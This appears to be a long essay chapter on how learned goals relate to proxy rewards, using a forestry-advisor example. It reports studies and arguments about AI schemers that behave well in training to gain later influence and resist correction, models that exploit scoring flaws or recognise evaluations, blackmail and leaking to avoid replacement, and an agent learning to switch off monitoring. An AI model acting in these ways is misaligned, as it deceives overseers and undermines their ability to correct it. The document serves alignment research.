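Lang and colleagues show which policy scores best. But several different learned goals could lead an advisor to give the same high-scoring advice, and those goals might lead to different advice later. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) offers a way to estimate which goals training will favour.

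Their model treats training as selection among the many patterns of computation that influence a network's actions. Training strengthens the patterns behind rewarded actions and weakens the others. A *motivation* is a pattern that favours actions expected to lead to some result. Like a learned goal, a motivation describes behaviour and needn't correspond to any single part of the network.

To use the model, we draw a causal diagram. Suppose a coding agent's reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model. The agent's actions affect the tests and the score, which determine the reward, and the reward determines how much influence a motivation has once the system is in use. For any motivation, we then ask what actions it would lead to in training, and how much those actions would increase the motivation's later influence. Mallen and Shlegeris sum up the result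 as "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for".

The correlation between the proxy and reward has to hold when the agent pursues the proxy. Suppose a motivation favours a high reward number in a log file. If the agent can raise that number only by passing tests, the reward used in training rises too, and the motivation gains influence. If the agent can edit the file, it can raise the number without raising that reward.

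In the planting advisor's diagram, one path runs from the advice to the foresters' rating and then to influence after training. Another runs from the advice to the forest in fifty years, which does not affect training. A motivation to grow lasting forests therefore gains influence only to the extent that the foresters rate the resulting advice highly.

Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motivation that can earn the highest possible reward. *Fitness-seekers* pursue influence after training, or a close cause of it, such as reward. A fitness-seeking advisor would aim for high ratings. Developers could in principle catch such a system by offering it a high reward for a clearly harmful action, since a system that seeks reward would accept.

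*Schemers* score well in training so that they can gain influence afterwards and use it to pursue their goal. Mallen and Shlegeris consider them the most dangerous kind, because almost any long-term goal gives a system a reason to gain power. They also note that a schemer could have the developers' own goal. An advisor that favoured lasting forests might flatter the foresters throughout training so that it would be released unchanged, and then recommend oaks. It would score as high as any rating-seeker, even though the old forest never affected a reward. Mallen would still worry about such a system, because it would resist correction if its goal turned out to be slightly wrong.

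*Kludges* are combinations of narrower motivations that together produce high-scoring behaviour. The advisor might favour poplars on wet ground, short thinning plans and a confident tone, with no shared motivation behind them. Mallen and Shlegeris expect some pressure against kludges, because each new kind of training task rewards a general motivation that already covers it. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward, one narrow motivation for each might be enough.

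The developers' intended goal is usually less fit than these three, because the ratings sometimes reward something else, but training may still produce it. Models are still strongly influenced by what they learned from human text before reinforcement learning, and many current models probably finish training without learning certain exploits that would have been rewarded, because they never happened to try them. Developers also test systems before release and retrain those that behave badly. This selects against systems that openly chase the score, but it can favour schemers that behave well under inspection.

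Mallen and Shlegeris discuss outcomes too distant to measure directly. Developers who want a system to be good at advancing AI over many years can't wait for the result, so they might reward what they judge to be progress. A motivation to bring about the distant result can then gain influence, because the developers designed the feedback to correlate with that result. The same could happen with the foresters' ratings. The selection model therefore allows for an advisor that favours old forests, but it implies that one that favours high ratings would score at least as well, and that the agency couldn't tell from the ratings alone which one it has.

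Oliver Habryka objected that the essay left out reflection, the possibility that a capable system might examine and revise its own motivations. Mallen agreed in May 2026 that this might turn out to be the main influence on what AI systems pursue. Another reader asked what happens if systems keep learning after release. Mallen answered that one would then have to apply the model to a particular moment, taking into account everything that had shaped the system up to that point.

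A more damaging objection is that the first dangerous systems will probably score far below the maximum, so their starting tendencies may matter more than what would be optimal. The same reader pointed out that the most promising current methods shape behaviour with written descriptions of good conduct, and that these methods are hard to fit into a model about reward. Mallen answered that much of this training does use reinforcement, and that the diagram can include any selection process. But Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that their definition of a motivation is broad enough to describe any behaviour. This generality means the model predicts little until someone adds assumptions about which motivations a network forms easily.

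Those assumptions are in dispute. One argument for expecting schemers is that a huge number of long-term goals would lead to scheming, while relatively few goals count as fitness-seeking. A reader objected that counting goals proves nothing unless we know how likely a network is to form each one. The objection seems right, and we can't get those likelihoods from the selection model.

### When a step becomes the goal

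Raters can also create a proxy when they try to reward progress towards a distant outcome by rating the steps along the way. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how this can go badly wrong. In their opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that learns only from her choice can't tell which, and it may keep cooking vegetables when she would have preferred a healthier ice cream.

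Reinforcement learning distinguishes the *reward* of a state, which is how good it is in itself, from its *value*, which is how much reward will follow from it relative to the long-run average of the best policy. A seedling, for example, has little reward but a lot of value. Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy conflates the two if it is a weighted mixture of them.

They study a world with three states. The common state has a reward of 0, an intermediate step has a reward of −1, and the goal has a large reward M. An agent that tries to leave the common state rarely succeeds. From the intermediate step, it can move to the goal or stay where it is. After the goal, it returns to the common state and has to wait again.

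Suppose M is 100 and the agent waits an average of 100 time steps in the common state. A full cycle then takes 102 time steps and earns 99, or about 0.97 per time step, which is the best possible average. Now suppose the proxy gives the intermediate step a reward of 5 instead of −1, because people like to see the agent get there. The full cycle now earns a proxy reward of 105, or about 1.03 per time step, but staying at the intermediate step forever earns 5 per time step. An agent trained on the proxy stays there, and its true average is −1, the worst possible in this world. Any proxy reward above about 0.99 for the intermediate step has the same effect, even though 0.99 is less than one hundredth of the reward for the goal.

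Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens with any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, if M is large enough and the wait is long enough. They also prove that a standard method of learning from comparisons can produce the conflation by itself. The method assumes that people comparing clips judge only the rewards in them. Suppose people instead compare two moves from the same starting point, and judge each by both its immediate reward and where it leads. If the comparisons link all the states, the reward function the method learns is the value function plus a constant. In the three-state world, with the same average wait, an agent trained on that function gets stuck at the intermediate step whenever M is above about 1.01. When the clips are longer, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

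Marklund and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2018 experiment with Atari games by Ibarz and colleagues. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to get a key and finish the level. The reward function the agent learned from people gave high scores for climbing the ladder. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because it could collect reward on the ladder indefinitely, while finishing the level would have ended the reward.

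The result about learning from comparisons is general, but the proofs that the agent gets stuck cover only the three-state world. Marklund and colleagues also expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real systems. They suggest trouble is likely when an agent can't return to the rewarding states often but can easily stay in states that merely lead to them. One of their hypothetical examples is an AI therapist for obsessive–compulsive disorder that earns reward each time a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, and nothing more once the patient is cured. Another is a system that earns reward for steps towards shutting itself down, and can keep earning it only if it never finishes.

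The planting advisor could have the same problem if landowners kept coming back to it and every successful count earned a new reward. Advice to clear the plot and replant every few years would then score better than advice that produced one lasting forest. If the agency scores each plot only once, the advisor may still recommend species that do well early, but it has no incentive to keep the forest young.

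### Behaviour in recent models

Experiments with language models show the same tendency outside small worlds. Lang and colleagues cite two 2024 studies as detailed evidence that deceptive behaviour can emerge when evaluators see only part of the work or have little time. One is by Denison and colleagues, and the other is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), by Wen and colleagues.

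More recent evidence suggests that what a model learns about its evaluators can depend on the setting. Mallen and Shlegeris cite an experiment at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in which a model exploited flaws in the scoring of coding tasks but behaved well in ordinary conversation. They interpret this as a motivation that is active only in some contexts, which would make the model a kludge. They also say that Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, seems to have become somewhat better at recognising evaluations, perhaps because its developers trained it on material too similar to their tests. If so, the model would have learned partly to satisfy the tests.

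Mallen and Shlegeris point out that a system could exploit a score in the same way because of a general tendency to seek reward, a narrow habit of making tests pass, or some longer-term goal. A system with only the narrow habit may do nothing unusual when there are no tests. These experiments therefore support the claim that training can teach models to satisfy evaluators at the expense of the task much more strongly than they support any particular account of what those models would do in other settings.

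### When a proxy is good enough

Developers can reply that every objective needs some proxy, and that a good enough one does no harm. This is true if the proxy score is close to the true value for every policy. Suppose the two never differ by more than d. The policy with the highest proxy score may be up to d worse than its score, and the best policy may be up to d better than its score, so choosing by the proxy loses at most 2d. If the seedling count predicted the share of plots with a healthy forest at fifty years to within 2 percentage points, whatever advice the system gave, then training on the count would lose at most 4 points.

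The words "whatever the advice" matter most here, because the limit on the error has to hold for every policy that training might find. A count that predicted old forests well for all the plans foresters have written so far could still be badly wrong for plans the advisor invents to raise the count.

The error also has to be small compared with the average reward per time step. In the three-state world, a proxy reward of 1 for the intermediate step is wrong by 2. That error is small next to the goal's reward of 100 but larger than the best policy's average of 0.97 per time step, and an agent that stays at the intermediate step makes it at every time step.

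A proxy can also be inaccurate but harmless, as long as it still ranks the best policy first. In the CUDA example with even odds of success, a rater who is 90 per cent sure that silence hides a failure is quite wrong about an agent that stops after installing the drivers. Training still selects the best policy, because the rater's error is about stopping, which isn't the best policy. Lang and colleagues also construct a case in which the rater overestimates a policy that is optimal.

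Rewards for progress can be safe too, if they take a particular form. Marklund and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell showing how to add such rewards without changing which policies are best. The method gives each state a number, adds reward when the agent moves to a state with a higher number, and subtracts reward when it moves to a lower one. (With a discount factor, the formula adjusts these amounts slightly.) An agent that climbs a ladder is rewarded once, loses that reward if it climbs down, and gains nothing by waiting at the top. If the numbers are poor guesses about what leads to the goal, they may slow learning, but they don't change which policy is best. However, this protection applies only when these rewards are added to the true reward, which a developer can't do without observing the true reward.

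Training may also fail to find the policies that exploit a proxy. An advisor trained briefly on ordinary plots might never discover the trick with the nursery saplings, and the count would then serve the agency well. Longer training and more capable systems weaken this protection because both make the advisor more likely to find the trick.

For the planting advisor, the two-year count is a good proxy wherever ranking plans by it gives the same order as ranking them by the forest's condition in fifty years. Records from old plantations could help the agency find out where that holds, but only for plans that foresters have tried before.

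## The view that learned goals can extend beyond the feedback

To raise the two-year seedling count, the advisor has to understand much about soil, roots and shade, which still matter when the trees are fifty years old. On this view, training strengthens the reasoning behind successful advice, and that reasoning may lead the system to favour outcomes that nobody has counted. The system may also have already learned what an old forest is from its initial training text, so later training only has to connect its advice to that concept.

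### Reward as a cause of goals

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that people are wrong to assume a trained system will pursue reward. In his example, someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press makes the robot's recent actions more likely in similar situations. The robot's network was processing trash and bins when it took those actions, so the press strengthens rules such as "if there is trash in the middle of the view, grab it", and the robot learns a goal about trash. The robot may later work out that the button causes these changes, but it has never acted for the sake of the button, so this discovery gives it no reason to seize the button.

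One objection is that training selects for systems that collect a lot of reward. Turner accepts this, but points out that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for earning reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects. He adds that an agent that already favours tidying would have reason not to press the button, because pressing it could change it into an agent that no longer tidies.

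Some learning methods provably converge on the policy with the highest reward under certain conditions, but Turner argues that real systems don't meet those conditions. Under them, a learner would eventually travel to the other side of the world to take a drug if the drug were rewarding enough. A real robot never tries most of the actions open to it, and it would soon destroy itself if it did.

In the planting advisor, the counts might strengthen a habit of matching species to soil, which is good for old forests as well as seedlings. But they could equally strengthen a preference for large nursery saplings. Turner's argument gives some reason to expect a learned goal about things in the world, but we can't predict from it which things the goal will be about.

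Turner has also narrowed his argument. He originally described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he withdrew that wording as not true in general, and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. In September 2023 he added that the essay is about *model-free policy gradient* methods, which adjust a policy directly from the rewards its actions received, without using a model of the environment to plan.

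Even within that scope, a policy can learn to follow reward. Suppose a network with a memory repeatedly chooses between two levers and sees the reward from each choice. Only one lever gives a reward, and which one does changes from time to time. A model-free method can train the network to switch levers after a run of failures, and the network will keep doing so after training ends and its parameters are fixed. A chatbot that sees its user's reactions might learn to follow reward in this way, but the planting advisor couldn't, because it never sees the seedling counts.

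### Is the task or the reward easier to learn?

Christiano was sceptical of Turner's essay. He argued that if a system understands the world well, choosing whatever should lead to reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so training should select for reward-seeking over time. He thought an agent could plausibly settle on completing the task before exploring the alternatives, but only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice.

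Steve Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied that reward and task completion usually occur together in the first examples an agent meets, so the agent could come to favour either or both. If it favoured task completion, it might be capable enough to avoid experiences that would change its goal by the time the two no longer occurred together. Byrnes still preferred a weaker version of Turner's claim, that agents won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. Another commenter objected that an agent able to predict how reward will change it can also predict the reward itself, and would normally pursue it. Turner answered that people recognised vices as self-reinforcing, and avoided them, long before they knew anything about reward circuits in the brain.

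Lukas Finnveden argued that Byrnes's story is plausible if reward and task differ only in extreme cases, such as an agent taking control of its own reward, but less plausible if they differ slightly everywhere. For example, a system trained on human ratings can almost always get slightly higher ratings by working out what the rater will like. Byrnes replied that other features of training, such as penalties that favour simpler networks, could outweigh a small advantage in reward.

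The foresters' ratings fit Finnveden's second case because they will be slightly wrong on nearly every plot. Whether the network learns to please the foresters depends on how strongly training pushes it to do so and on what it can learn easily. Neither side of the exchange gave measurements of these two factors.

Turner had expected a system to acquire goals about the world before it knew what reward was. He has since given up that argument, because language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen a tendency to seek it. He still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce systems that mainly pursue the reward signal for its own sake. Language models also already have concepts of things in the world, such as forests, so training could instead give them goals about those things that extend beyond the feedback.

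### Concepts that come from text

Developers first train a language model to predict enormous amounts of text, a stage called *pretraining*. The text includes forestry manuals, growth tables and accounts of failed plantations. A model that predicts such text well can describe how an oak wood changes between its second year and its fiftieth, even though nobody has scored it on the state of a forest.

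A model that can describe a good forest does not necessarily favour one, since it can also describe how to ruin a forest. Several methods therefore train models on written values, to try to tie behaviour to concepts the model already has. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its models, and describe the document as crucial to training. *Deliberative alignment* trains a model on answers that include written reasoning about the developers' rules.

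*Character training* shapes an assistant's general manner and apparent values. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version in *Open Character Training*. They begin with about ten first-person statements describing traits, such as a willingness to tease people gently. A teacher model answers questions while following these statements, and they train a student model to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. The student then writes about its own character and converses with itself, and they train it on the resulting text.

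A written value such as "favour forests that last" could give the planting advisor the agency's goal, but not the knowledge of which seed source will survive a disease at thirty years. That knowledge has to come from outside the two-year counts, like the 90 per cent estimate in Kosoy's example.

### How far training on written values carries

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that text can determine which values a model learns when its training examples fit more than one. The researchers trained two copies of a small model on different sets of artificial documents. One set explained certain cheese preferences by the value of affordability, and the other explained the same preferences by pro-American values. The researchers then trained both copies on identical conversations expressing those preferences, such as liking cream cheese more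 than Brie. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Since both copies saw the same conversations, the difference must come from the documents.

Li and colleagues then tried the method on *agentic misalignment*, in which a model working as an office assistant takes harmful actions to protect itself or its goals. In the test, the model reads in company email that it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this by, for example, leaking secrets. The training examples were short conversations that involved no such choices. Training on both the documents and the examples cut the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in another. A version of deliberative alignment lowered it to 48 and 14 per cent, respectively. With many more examples,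 though, the deliberative version came close to zero on the second model too, so the documents' advantage may shrink as developers use more data.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on Claude Sonnet 4. It compares several sets of training conversations, whose sizes are given in tokens (words or pieces of words). The rates below are averages over three tests, of blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

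| Training conversations | Size in tokens | Rate of harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| The model behaves well in dilemmas similar to the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with answers that discuss the ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| The model advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

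The last row is the most relevant to goals beyond the feedback. In those conversations the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, whereas in the tests the model faces the dilemma and can act. The advice conversations still worked as well as a set 28 times larger that closely resembled the tests. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal, as the rate rose to 19 per cent when Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution.

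They think that a model falls back on what pretraining led it to expect of an AI when its safety training doesn't cover a situation well. For instance, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65 to 19 per cent, and the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed these expectations during pretraining. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent, while adding documents about misbehaving AI raised it. Later training weakened both effects but didn't remove them.

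The best timing for such training is less clear. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) attached short first-person reflections, written to follow a constitution, to about a tenth of the pretraining documents. They tested the models on moral dilemmas that the training never targeted. In one, an AI finds faked results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must choose between reporting them and keeping the drug available. Models trained on the reflections from the start made fewer risky choices and ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values. Adding the reflections only at the end of pretraining gave no improvement over leaving them out.

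Minder and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with the large effects Li and Kutasov found from documents introduced after pretraining. Minder and colleagues used much smaller models, short reflections instead of long explanations, and a test based on the probabilities that models gave to two fixed answers, any of which might explain the difference. The advantage of starting early grew from about 4 points to 19 when they moved to a larger model and more text, so it doesn't appear to be limited to the smallest models. The advantage also depended on later training that linked the assistant to the character in the reflections.

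A bigger difficulty for developers is that the wording of a value is a poor guide to what else training on it will change. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained separate models on 49 values from Claude's constitution and measured how each model's behaviour shifted on 66 values. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values had a correlation of only 0.05 with the measured shifts. Similarity between the network's internal activity when it applied the two values had a correlation of 0.45, where a perfect prediction of that kind would score about 0.89. So if the agency trained an advisor to care about old forests, it could predict almost none of the side effects from reading the instruction.

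These experiments are strong evidence that a learned goal can cover situations that training never included. But in each experiment, a person or another model could read and judge the answer. A transcript can easily reveal blackmail, for example, but not the state of a forest fifty years from now. Experiments in which weak supervisors train stronger models come closer to the forest case. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that their methods don't replace good rewards and wouldn't stop a model from learning to exploit a scoring system that rewards doing so.

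### The pointers problem

A system can attach its behaviour to the right concept only if it has that concept. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, explains why it might not. He imagines a person who chooses actions to maximise E[u(X)], the expected value of a function u of some variables X, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. The person never observes these variables directly, but uses their own model of the world to infer them from what they see and hear.

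A person who wants something to be good wouldn't be satisfied with merely believing that it was. Suppose an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds, some of which contain a genocide in an obscure country, and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank these worlds lower only when the pictures happen to include news reports of mass graves, because otherwise they don't notice the genocide. The AI may conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news.

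It would be better for the AI to work with X directly, but X belongs to the person's model. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to actually be happy, although there are no ghosts. If the AI adopts the person's model, it inherits the person's mistakes about the world, but a better model may not include the things the person cares about. The *pointers problem* is to find what, if anything, in the world or in the AI's model corresponds to the variables in the person's model, and to say what "corresponds" means.

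The same problem could arise in forestry. Suppose the agency's idea of a healthy forest includes a natural balance that every wood returns to if people leave it alone. An advisor with a better grasp of ecology might have detailed representations of storms, pests, seed and soil, but none that matches this balance. More measurements of forests wouldn't show which combination of those things the agency meant. The advisor could favour whatever foresters call balanced, but then it would again be trying to please its raters.

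Watching what people do doesn't settle it either. Wentworth points out that we may care about people whom our choices will never affect, so our choices can't show how much we care about them. De Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, accepts that people value far more than their actions reveal, but argues that an AI could infer the rest because human values have a rational structure that lets some be worked out from others. If a landowner wants clean water for the village downstream and knows that old woods protect it, an advisor could infer that the landowner has some concern for old woods. This seems a good way to recover values that serve other values, but it helps less with things people value for their own sake, and any inference depends on the assumed structure being right.

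### Do capable learners form the same concepts?

Wentworth himself suggests a partial answer. The word "tree" refers to a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and looking at one tree tells you a good deal about the next. An alien or an AI with a very different model of the world would have reason to notice the same pattern, because it helps with prediction. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is the claim that capable learners tend to arrive at similar concepts in this way. If it is true of the things people value, an AI that models the world well will usually have the concepts its developers need, and the developers will only have to find them.

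Liu and colleagues report initial evidence that different models share concepts, in this case a common space of values. For each of 66 values, they recorded how a model's internal activity differed between answers that supported the value and answers that opposed it. They then measured how similar these differences were for every pair of values, which gave a map of how the values relate in that model. Across models from the Olmo and Qwen families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the maps had an average correlation of 0.84 between models.

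However, the models are all networks of a similar kind that learned from human writing. They may agree because the world contains these patterns, or because the writing does. The test also compares models with each other, not with people. On that comparison, the near-zero correlation for written descriptions is a warning, because it suggests that values that look alike on paper may not be close together in a network. (It is an imperfect warning, since a score for similarity between two sentences is a crude stand-in for how people understand the values.)

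Maiya and colleagues showed that training can bring models' preferences together. Three models' rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before character training and 0.87 afterwards. But all three had trained on the same statements with answers from the same teacher, so the rise is little further evidence that they would have formed the same concepts on their own.

The hypothesis is also most convincing for things like trees, where a poor concept leads to wrong predictions. A learner that grouped trees with telegraph poles would soon make such errors. Learners have no such reason to converge on the parts of a concept that don't affect anything they observe.

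### Errors that outcomes can't correct

The two-year count would correct an advisor that believed oaks thrive in standing water, because its seedlings would die, but it can't correct one that has come to favour lasting forests and treats the two seed sources as equally durable because its manuals were written before the oak disease arrived. Foresters who read the same manuals won't correct it either. Someone might still find the error, for example by studying an old plantation where the disease has struck, and the agency could then train the advisor on the new information.

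## The view that the objective should be rebuilt around what can be tested

On this view, developers should build the objective around what tests can reveal from the start. Most of the outcomes they care about are only partly hidden. For example, someone who studied an old plantation could find out that one seed source dies of disease at thirty years. Developers can therefore restate the objective as the result that some test would give, and then work out when the system or its trainers should run the test. The objective then leaves out anything that no test could reveal, but developers can again use learning theory to get guarantees about what remains.

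### Rewards that an experiment can estimate

Kosoy's two-action example was hopeless because two states had different rewards but produced the same observations. The rest of *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* rules this out by changing what counts as a state. An *instrumental state* gives the probability of every sequence of observations for every sequence of actions the agent might take. Two situations with the same probabilities are therefore the same instrumental state and must have the same reward.

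An *instrumental reward function* gives each of these states a reward and meets two conditions. It must be continuous, which implies that differences that appear only in the very distant future barely affect the reward. The reward of a mixture of two states must also be the corresponding weighted average of their rewards. No experiment can distinguish a fifty-fifty mixture of a state with reward 1 and a state with reward 0 from a coin toss between them, so the mixture must have reward 1/2.

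Kosoy proves that for every instrumental reward function there is an experiment, certain to end eventually, whose average score equals the reward of the state the world was in when the experiment began. The score is therefore an unbiased estimate of that reward, but a single run can be far off. For rewards between 0 and 1, Kosoy's construction allows scores from −2 to 2. Conversely, any experiment that is certain to end, with any bounded way of scoring it, defines an instrumental reward function.

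Developers can therefore specify an objective by describing a test, which avoids one part of the pointers problem. A test refers to actions and observations, not to things in the developers' model of the world, so a system with a very different model can still work out what the result would be. But if the agency's idea of a healthy forest includes a natural balance that doesn't exist, someone still has to decide which tests should stand in for it. Kosoy suggests, among other things, looking for the simplest instrumental reward function that agrees with the original wherever the original applies. The essay leaves the details to future work.

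The choice of test matters because the test defines the reward. The theorem guarantees that the system can estimate that reward, but not that the reward is what the developers meant. If the agency's test is a crew's report, a plot that looks healthy only to that crew still has a high reward. Using a closer inspection as the test would define a different objective.

### When looking spoils the result

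Some tests destroy what they measure. Kosoy imagines an agent that has to make paperclips inside a closed box. Levers on the outside control mechanical arms that shape scrap metal, and sounds from the box give only hints about what is happening. Opening the shutter on the box's window shows the metal for a moment, but it also makes the arms move chaotically and ruin whatever they had made. A few mice running around inside also do damage.

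An agent with an instrumental reward function has a sensible plan, whereas an agent whose goal was to see paperclips would be stuck. It tries a sequence of levers, opens the shutter, and treats what it sees as evidence about the metal just before the shutter moved. After enough trials, it knows which sequences make paperclips. It then keeps the shutter closed most of the time, so it never sees most of the paperclips it makes.

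The forestry agency could do much the same with its large nursery saplings. Digging up a tree to check for cramped roots kills it, so nobody would inspect a whole plantation this way. But digging up a few hundred trees could show which nursery stock to avoid, and the advisor could apply that lesson to plots where nobody digs.

### How long the test takes

Kosoy also proves a regret bound for an agent that can see which state it is in but may not know what the state means. In the example, a robot sorts gold and silver balls by weight. It can see each ball's colour, but it has to weigh some to learn which metal is heavier. The learner in the proof picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how likely each currently seems, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Then it stops to run the reward experiment, updates its beliefs and picks again.

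As the discount factor γ approaches 1, and leaving out a constant and a logarithmic factor, the learner's average regret per step is at most about

∛[ (1 − γ) · (τ + t) · D ]

Here t is the longest time the reward experiment takes on average, τ measures how much the agent's long-run total can depend on where it starts, and D measures the complexity of the set of reward functions the agent considers possible. If we treat 1/(1 − γ) as the number of steps that matter, regret per step halves when that number grows eightfold, which is the rate for hard games in partial monitoring. Kosoy warns that the formula omits a term that shrinks faster but might still be large in practice, because it depends on how complicated the world's dynamics are.

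The planting advisor's objective, "a healthy forest in fifty years", is a valid instrumental reward because someone can wait fifty years and look, but it makes t fifty years. To keep the bound at the same level, the agent's horizon has to grow in proportion to τ + t, so the guarantee is meaningful only for a learner that runs for many times fifty years. An objective can therefore pass Kosoy's test for being learnable and still be useless for any training run a developer could carry out.

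The bound also requires τ to be finite, which rules out traps, meaning mistakes whose harm never ends. An advisor that had an ancient wood cut down would have made such a mistake.

### After the system is gone

Kosoy's definitions don't fit the bodyguard robot that is destroyed while saving someone. If we added a special observation that the robot receives forever after its destruction and never before, all futures after that point would look the same to the robot. They would form a single instrumental state with a single reward, whether the person lived or died, so the robot would have no reason to step in front of the bullets only when doing so helps.

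We could instead pretend that the destroyed robot goes on as a "ghost", which keeps observing the world but can't affect it. The reward could then depend on whether the person survived. Kosoy considers this construction fragile and unlikely to guarantee reasonable behaviour. Destruction is also usually a trap, so the regret bound wouldn't apply. A more promising idea is to add an external advisor who knows which irreversible actions are acceptable, and let the agent defer to the advisor. Kosoy thought a regret bound for this arrangement was plausible, but hadn't worked one out. If the advisor would sometimes choose to shut the agent down, the agent would help with its own shutdown.

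The planting advisor has a milder form of the same difficulty, because the agency will probably replace it within a few years. Its trainers or their successors will still be around to inspect the forest, so an objective based on what they would observe might avoid the problem. But Kosoy's bound is about an agent that runs the tests itself.

### A second process that decides when the reward appears

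In the box, the agent chooses when to look, but often when an agent can look depends partly on other people or equipment. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot that gets feedback from its owner, who is sometimes out, and from sensors that may not cover the whole home.

A *Markov decision process* is the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Parisi and colleagues add a second such process, the *monitor*, with its own states (the owner is in or out), actions (ask for feedback) and rewards, which are usually negative. At every step, the environment produces a reward, and the monitor determines whether the agent sees that reward or a blank. The agent's goal is to maximise the sum of the monitor's rewards and all the environment's rewards,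 including those it never sees.

An agent can easily misread a blank, meaning a reward it did not observe, as zero. Suppose an agent moves between three places, A, B and C. Moving from B to A gives a reward of −10, and returning gives 2. Moving from B to C gives −1, and returning gives 1. The agent can ask to see any reward without penalty. Shuttling between B and C is best, because each round trip totals 0, while a round trip to A totals −8. But if the agent doesn't ask to see the −10 and counts it as zero, the round trip to A seems to total 2, so the agent repeats it forever.

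The button grid tests several ways of handling blanks. The agent starts in a corner of a three-by-three grid and has to reach a goal worth 1, and some cells on the way cost 10. One action in one cell presses a button that switches monitoring on or off. While monitoring is on, the agent sees its rewards but loses 0.2 per step, so five monitored steps cancel out the goal. Monitoring starts on or off at random. The best policy is to walk around the penalty cells to the goal and, if monitoring is on, to switch it off along the way. The five learning methods differ only in how they deal with a missing reward:

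| What the learner does about a missing reward | Policy it learns in the button grid |
|---|---|
| Counts it as zero | Walks over penalty cells, presses the button and goes to the goal |
| Skips the update | Reaches the goal if monitoring is on, but never turns it off; moves at random if monitoring is off |
| Values the task and the monitoring separately, then picks the action with the highest sum | Walks into the wall in the starting corner when monitoring is on |
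| Values them separately, but puts the task first | Reaches the goal safely but leaves monitoring on |
| Fills in the blank from a model of the rewards it has seen | The best policy |

In all 100 runs, each method ended with the policy in the table. The last method works because its reward model depends only on what the agent does in the grid, not on whether the agent is monitored. Once the reward model has learned a cell's penalty, it applies that penalty on unmonitored steps too.

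Parisi and colleagues prove that this method converges to the best policy if the agent can get from any situation to any other, every reward is visible under some circumstances, and the monitor never shows a false reward. But when the rewards were noisy, a learner that always saw them converged up to twice as fast as one that didn't.

### Solvable and hopeless cases

If an agent never sees some of the rewards, it has to consider every reward function that fits what it can see. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* calls a problem *solvable* if at least one policy is best under all of those reward functions, and *unsolvable* otherwise. The extreme case is a *hopeless* problem, where every policy is best under at least one of them, as when the monitor never shows any reward. *Hopeless* has a narrower meaning here than in partial monitoring.

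By these definitions, the agency's problem is unsolvable but not hopeless as long as the feedback stops at two years. The agency can use the counts to rule out trees that die early, but not to choose between the two seed sources.

### Looking for the rewards that can be seen

A learner can fail at a solvable problem if it never makes the observations it needs. In the corridor, for example, the optimistic learner takes the nearer coin without pressing the button. Using a reward model to fill in the missing rewards doesn't help, because the model stays wrong until the learner presses the button.

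The solution in *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024), the paper with the corridor, is to separate exploring from earning reward. The agent counts how often it has taken each action in each state and picks the least-tried combination as a target. It then divides the logarithm of the time elapsed by the number of times it has tried the target. If the ratio is above a threshold, it heads for the target. Otherwise, it takes the action it estimates is best. With a threshold of 1, for example, an agent that has been running for a million steps explores only if it has tried some action in some state fewer than 14 times.

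To reach its targets, the agent learns a separate set of values that measure how soon and how often an action leads to each target. It learns them from a reward that is 1 when it reaches the target and 0 otherwise. The agent can always see this reward, so exploration works equally well when every real reward is hidden. Parisi and colleagues prove that the agent tries everything infinitely often while the share of time it spends exploring falls to zero. Under the same three conditions as before, its behaviour converges to the best policy.

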